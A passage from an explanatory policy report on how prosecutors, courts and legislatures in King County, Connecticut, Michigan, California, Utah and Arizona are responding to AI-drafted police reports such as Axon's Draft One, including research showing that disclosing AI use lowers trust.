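A more practical objection is that people who disclose AI use in detail are penalised for their candour. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in each one people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%. The effect persisted when people said that AI had only proofread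 the work or that a human had reviewed it, the two main reassurances in MCAO's sample.

More detail may make the loss worse. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed paragraph. Half were willing to subscribe to the outlet after no disclosure, 44% after one-line disclosures and 28% after detailed ones. Yet 22 of the 34 people analysed said they preferred the detailed version. The sample was small, and trust in individual articles fell for lifestyle stories but not political ones.

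People who write disclosures seem to anticipate this reaction. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of how authors report their use of AI, one participant planned to "keep it high level" and another planned to mention AI only if its role was substantial. An officer who had seen a colleague's suspect go free after an AI disclosure would have a stronger motive to limit what they disclose.

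Other evidence favors disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment with research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about whether AI had written the text. A disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the use of AI. This is a real risk with Draft One because Axon logs each use.

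None of these readers was a judicial officer applying a legal standard, so the percentages don't transfer to Fenzel's courtroom. A loss of trust can also be fair, since a commissioner should give less weight to a narrative that software mostly wrote and nobody checked. It is unfair when an officer who discloses the software and checks the narrative does worse than one who uses the same software and doesn't disclose it.

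Requiring every officer to disclose would reduce that advantage but would not restore trust. *The transparency dilemma*, by Schilke and Reimann, reports that trust falls whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. Commissioners could give officers credit for evidence of checking, such as a corrected error or an attached draft, so that officers benefit from providing the extra detail.

An honest officer who used Draft One should hesitate to sign MCAO's sample disclosure because of the phrase "solely as an administrative writing aid," but will paste it in if they don't read it carefully. An agency would need to change that sentence before adopting the wording for Draft One reports.

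## What have other prosecutors, courts and legislatures done?

MCAO's email is one of the milder responses to AI-written police narratives. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse to accept them, and Connecticut's chief prosecutor has suspended their use statewide. California and Utah have passed laws on what these reports must contain, and MCAO's sample disclosure would not meet California's requirements. Arizona appears to have no statute or court rule on the subject.

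Prosecutors can act faster than legislatures because police depend on them to take cases to court. Police1 reports that Atstupenas, the Massachusetts police chiefs' lawyer, told his October audience he did not expect the law to catch up before prosecutors did. He urged chiefs to meet their prosecutors before committing to the software. Otherwise, a department could buy a system whose reports the local prosecutor will not accept.

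### King County refuses them

In September 2024 the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office, which covers Seattle, told local police that it would not accept any narrative written with AI help. It was the first prosecutor's office in the country to announce this publicly, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). Daniel Clark, a chief deputy in the office, explained why in a memo that GeekWire obtained through a public records request.

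Clark wrote that most AI products do not meet the confidentiality rules for criminal justice information, because public chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from what users submit and may pass it on. Draft One does meet those rules, but he objected to it over accuracy. He expected officers reviewing a lot of material on deadline to miss small errors. His office had seen one "otherwise excellent" report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene.

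An error like that may not affect whether the suspect is guilty, but a defence lawyer can easily disprove it. Clark warned that the officer, having sworn that the report was accurate, would have no draft to show that the software made the mistake. Prosecutors might then have to disclose the false report in the officer's other cases, and the officer could not prove that the error was an oversight rather than a lie.

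Axon replied that it had calibrated the software to minimise "speculation or embellishments" and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. This does not address Clark's concern, because Clark assumed that officers would review the drafts and expected them to miss errors anyway.

Axon has since addressed one of Clark's complaints by letting agencies keep original drafts, starting in December 2025. An officer could now show where an error came from, but only after someone had found it, possibly in front of a jury. Clark called the refusal a decision "for now" and hoped the technology would become reliable enough to accept. The refusal was still in force in September 2026, according to WXYZ.

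The refusal seems to have influenced at least one large department. In July 2025 the Seattle Police Department (2025) said it had no plans to use AI software for reports, and noted the prosecutor's ban on Draft One. But the ban covers only criminal cases. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use* describes a complaint that a police employee had used AI to write emails and the kind of internal reports associated with the use of force. The city's police watchdog concluded the prosecutor's policy did not apply.

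The ban is also hard to enforce. The experienced supervisors in Adams's study could not tell which reports involved AI, and prosecutors probably can't either. King County can keep departments from buying Draft One, but it has to trust officers not to paste their notes into a chatbot.

### Connecticut suspends them

In 2026, Patrick Griffin, Connecticut's chief state's attorney, imposed a statewide moratorium on using AI "to draft, author and/or narrate criminal reports". The police chiefs' association and the State Police supported it, as Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*. The moratorium is meant to give agencies time to test the software, find its flaws and write rules for it.

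Griffin accepted that the technology would make police more efficient, but he objected that a report also depends on what an officer saw, smelled and feared, which software cannot get from audio. Under present conditions, he said, officers would be "swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard". That describes a Draft One narrative better than one an officer dictated to Truleo, but the moratorium's wording covers both.

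Captain Ryan Maynard, who researched purchasing options for the State Police, had more confidence in Draft One. He said it "is not going to fill in gaps", because it works only from the body-camera audio. The Australian draft that turned a woman's denial of threats into an accusation shows that relying on the audio alone is not enough to keep a narrative accurate.

The pause disrupted little police work. The president of the chiefs' association believed fewer than five departments had explored the software. New Haven had bought Draft One but was testing it only on low-priority calls that did not lead to an arrest. A similar pause in Arizona would disrupt more, since state troopers and Gilbert officers already use AI for arrest reports.

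Connecticut's public defenders had instead wanted a law requiring police to label AI-generated reports, keep every draft, and have the responsible officer sign each page and attest to its accuracy. Their bill would also have limited software companies' ability to sell the reports. The defenders' concern helped bring about the moratorium, which made their bill moot. WXYZ reports that the moratorium was still in effect in September 2026. When it ends, police will have to keep original drafts only if Griffin's rules or a new bill requires it.

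### Michigan's prosecutors differ

Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, wrote to every police chief in the county in September 2026. Worthy called AI-generated police reports "an area fraught with problems" because errors could jeopardise prosecutions, and told chiefs never to use AI without checking and double-checking the result. The letter did not ban the software. WXYZ reported that Worthy was also writing a countywide policy and expected to finish it within a few weeks.

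In neighbouring Macomb County, the prosecutor's office has declined to impose a single policy but asks departments to consult it before they start using the software. It wants safeguards including clear labels, meaningful editing, planted errors and a supervisor's approval. It isn't clear that every department in the county meets this standard. Police in Warren, for example, let AI write most of each narrative.

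Oakland County lets each police department set its own guidelines. Its chief assistant prosecutor, David Williams, said only that officers are responsible for the truth of their reports and must be ready to testify about them. In Kent County, where the sheriff's office uses AI only for non-violent offences, the undersheriff said prosecutors liked the AI reports and found them more thorough than some that officers had typed.

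On the published evidence, MCAO's position falls between Macomb's and Oakland's. MCAO suggested a disclosure and an assurance that the officer had reviewed the report, but it is not known to have asked for planted errors, a minimum amount of editing or advance consultation. The unpublished part of Van Dorn's email could change that comparison.

These offices disagree mainly about how well officers can catch errors when they review reports. If officers catch nearly all the errors that matter, Oakland's position is reasonable; otherwise, King County's is. Nobody has measured how many errors remain in filed reports, so King County is taking a precaution based on a few examples.

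How much police lose from that precaution depends on how useful the software is. The Manchester trial found no significant time saving, which suggests they would lose little by refusing it. But Warren's police commissioner, Eric Hawkins, told WXYZ that while skilled writers were getting little from Draft One, some weaker writers were seeing "huge benefits". If he is right, a ban would mainly hurt officers who already struggle to write good reports.

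### What California and Utah require

California's Senate Bill 524 became Chapter 587 of the state's 2025 statutes on 10 October, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires each police agency to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly by AI. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, such reports must name every AI program used and prominently state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

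The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that shows who used the AI and what video or audio footage, if any, went into the report. No AI-assisted draft except the final report counts as the officer's statement. This should protect an officer who corrects a false sentence, since a defence lawyer could not present the uncorrected draft as the officer's earlier account.

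In a press release from the bill's author, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argued that police narratives too often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. The law also bars software companies from selling or sharing police data, though they may use it to fix problems and improve accuracy.

The law's definition of AI covers software that drafts from camera recordings or turns an officer's dictation into a narrative, so the law applies to both Draft One and Truleo. The definition less clearly covers typing a few notes into ChatGPT, which involves neither a recording nor dictation.

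The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is older and shorter than California's law. It took effect on 7 May 2025 and requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI. The policy must tell employees which products they may use and for what tasks, explain why review matters, and warn that violations may lead to discipline. A report created wholly or partly with generative AI must include a disclaimer that it contains AI-generated content, and its author must certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy. These requirements also apply to other police records and, unlike California's, clearly cover general-purpose chatbots.

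The table compares both laws with MCAO's sample.

| | California | Utah | MCAO's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law | Law | Suggestion |
| Report names the AI program | Yes | No | No |
| Report states that AI wrote some of the text | Yes, in fixed words | Yes | No |
| Officer confirms having reviewed the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer vouches that the facts are correct | Yes | Not expressly | Yes |
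| Agency keeps the first draft | Yes | No | No |
| Agency records the user and the source footage | Yes | No | No |

An officer in California who used MCAO's wording unchanged would break the rules that the state requires agencies to adopt, because the wording omits the program's name and the mandatory sentence. The wording might also fail in Utah, because saying that AI helped with "grammar, organization, formatting, and narrative clarity" is not quite saying that the report contains AI-generated content. The trooper's disclosure in the DUI case would have failed in Utah because the trooper did not certify any review. The Gilbert officer's disclosure would probably have met Utah's requirements.

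Neither law would have fully met Fenzel's concerns. A label saying "either fully or in part" is as vague about the extent of AI use as the disclosures he found inadequate. California's first draft and audit trail could show much more, but the law leaves them with the police agency and doesn't require anyone to send them to court. A judge at a first hearing might therefore see only the label and the signature. The closest thing to the "original account" Fenzel wanted is what the officer typed or dictated before the software wrote the draft, and the law doesn't expressly require agencies to keep that.

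California's retention rule would be most useful when a defence lawyer can ask for the draft and compare it with the recording. The rule may already have helped outside the state, since Axon released its option to keep original drafts only weeks before SB 524 took effect, and Arizona departments can also turn that option on.

Utah's legislature considered going further with the *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The bill would have made agencies publish their AI policies and disclose whether they required each of a product's safeguards, left it off or let employees bypass it. The safeguards it listed closely match Draft One's: minimum editing, AI labels, planted errors and limits on the types of crime. Mother Jones found that officers in South Jordan could bypass the minimum-editing rule. Under the bill, residents could have learned this without a records request.

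The Utah Senate passed the bill 28–0. The House then struck its enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal force, and returned it on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). So the bill did not change the 2025 law.

### San Diego's answer to the California law

An agency can avoid the work of complying with SB 524 by not using AI for reports. In December 2025, San Diego's police department told officers that they could use only AI programs it had authorised, and that it had authorised none for writing reports, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*. The order came after SB 524 passed and shortly before it took effect, but the department's reasons are not public. The department could approve a product later without changing the rule.

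### A judge's footnote in Chicago

In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, Judge Sara Ellis (2025) criticized an immigration agent who used ChatGPT for a use-of-force report, in two sentences of a 233-page opinion. Protesters, journalists and clergy had sued over the force that federal agents used against them in and around Chicago in autumn 2025. Ellis found the government's evidence "simply not credible", largely because video contradicted it.

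One agent reported, for example, that a crowd was "becoming increasingly hostile", but the footage showed people standing there when agents first used force. Other agents wrote that a cyclist had thrown a bike at them, while the video showed agents taking a protester's bike and throwing it aside.

Ellis wrote that the agents' use of ChatGPT "further undermines" their credibility, as quoted in FOX 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago*. The word "further" shows that she already had other reasons to disbelieve them. She suggested only that ChatGPT "may explain" the inaccuracies, and an agent could wrongly call a quiet crowd hostile without it. Her opinion is good evidence that a judge may hold AI use against an officer whose report is wrong for some other reason, but weaker evidence that AI caused the errors.

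On 5 March 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, vacated the injunction that Ellis's opinion supported. The panel was divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026). The plaintiffs had asked to drop the case because the immigration operation seemed to be over, so there was probably no longer a live dispute. The majority also called the injunction overbroad in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026) because in practice it restrained every law enforcement officer in the executive branch.

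None of these reasons concerned ChatGPT, but the majority questioned how Ellis had assessed credibility. It noted that she had found the government's witnesses "categorically not credible" and that, because the plaintiffs dropped the case, no appeals court could decide whether this was an abuse of discretion. It warned later courts not to adopt her findings without more detailed analysis. A defence lawyer in Phoenix could still cite the footnote as an example of judicial concern, but it would carry little weight. The footnote would not have bound an Arizona court even if the injunction had survived.

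### Arizona has no specific rule yet

Arizona does not appear to have a statute or court rule specifically on AI in police reports. In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that "at least two states" had recently passed such laws and named only California and Utah. Harrington also assumed, in objecting to the DUI order, that no rule forbade the practice. Van Dorn would presumably have cited a rule if one had specified what judges wanted. General requirements still apply, including the officer's certification on Form IV.

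Arizona's Court of Appeals has dealt with AI in a different setting, sentencing. On 30 September 2026 it ordered a new sentencing for Gabriel Horcasitas, who had been convicted of manslaughter over a road-rage shooting. The victim's sister had used an AI-generated video in which her brother seemed to address the sentencing court. Pereira and Watts report that the appeals court found the judge had made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair" by considering the video.

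The decision is of little help to commissioners dealing with police narratives. The victim never spoke the words in the video, whereas an officer who signs an AI-assisted report adopts its words as his or her own. Sentencing also follows different rules from a first hearing on probable cause.

The Arizona Supreme Court declined to ban judges from using AI and has asked its AI steering committee to recommend rules for them, according to ABC15. The committee has to give the court only a status report by 1 March 2027, so final rules could take longer. Those rules might cover a commissioner who uses AI to write an order but not a trooper who uses it to write the narrative. The court could address police narratives through the rules of criminal procedure, for instance by specifying what an officer must file with Form IV when AI drafted the probable cause statement.

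Bryan Schwartz made a broader call to ABC15 for common guidelines covering police, lawyers and judges, though he did not suggest what they should contain. The case for them is strong in Maricopa County because the same commissioners receive reports from DPS, Phoenix and Gilbert, which check AI drafts in different ways. A commissioner who reads "I have reviewed the report" can't tell which checks the officer carried out.
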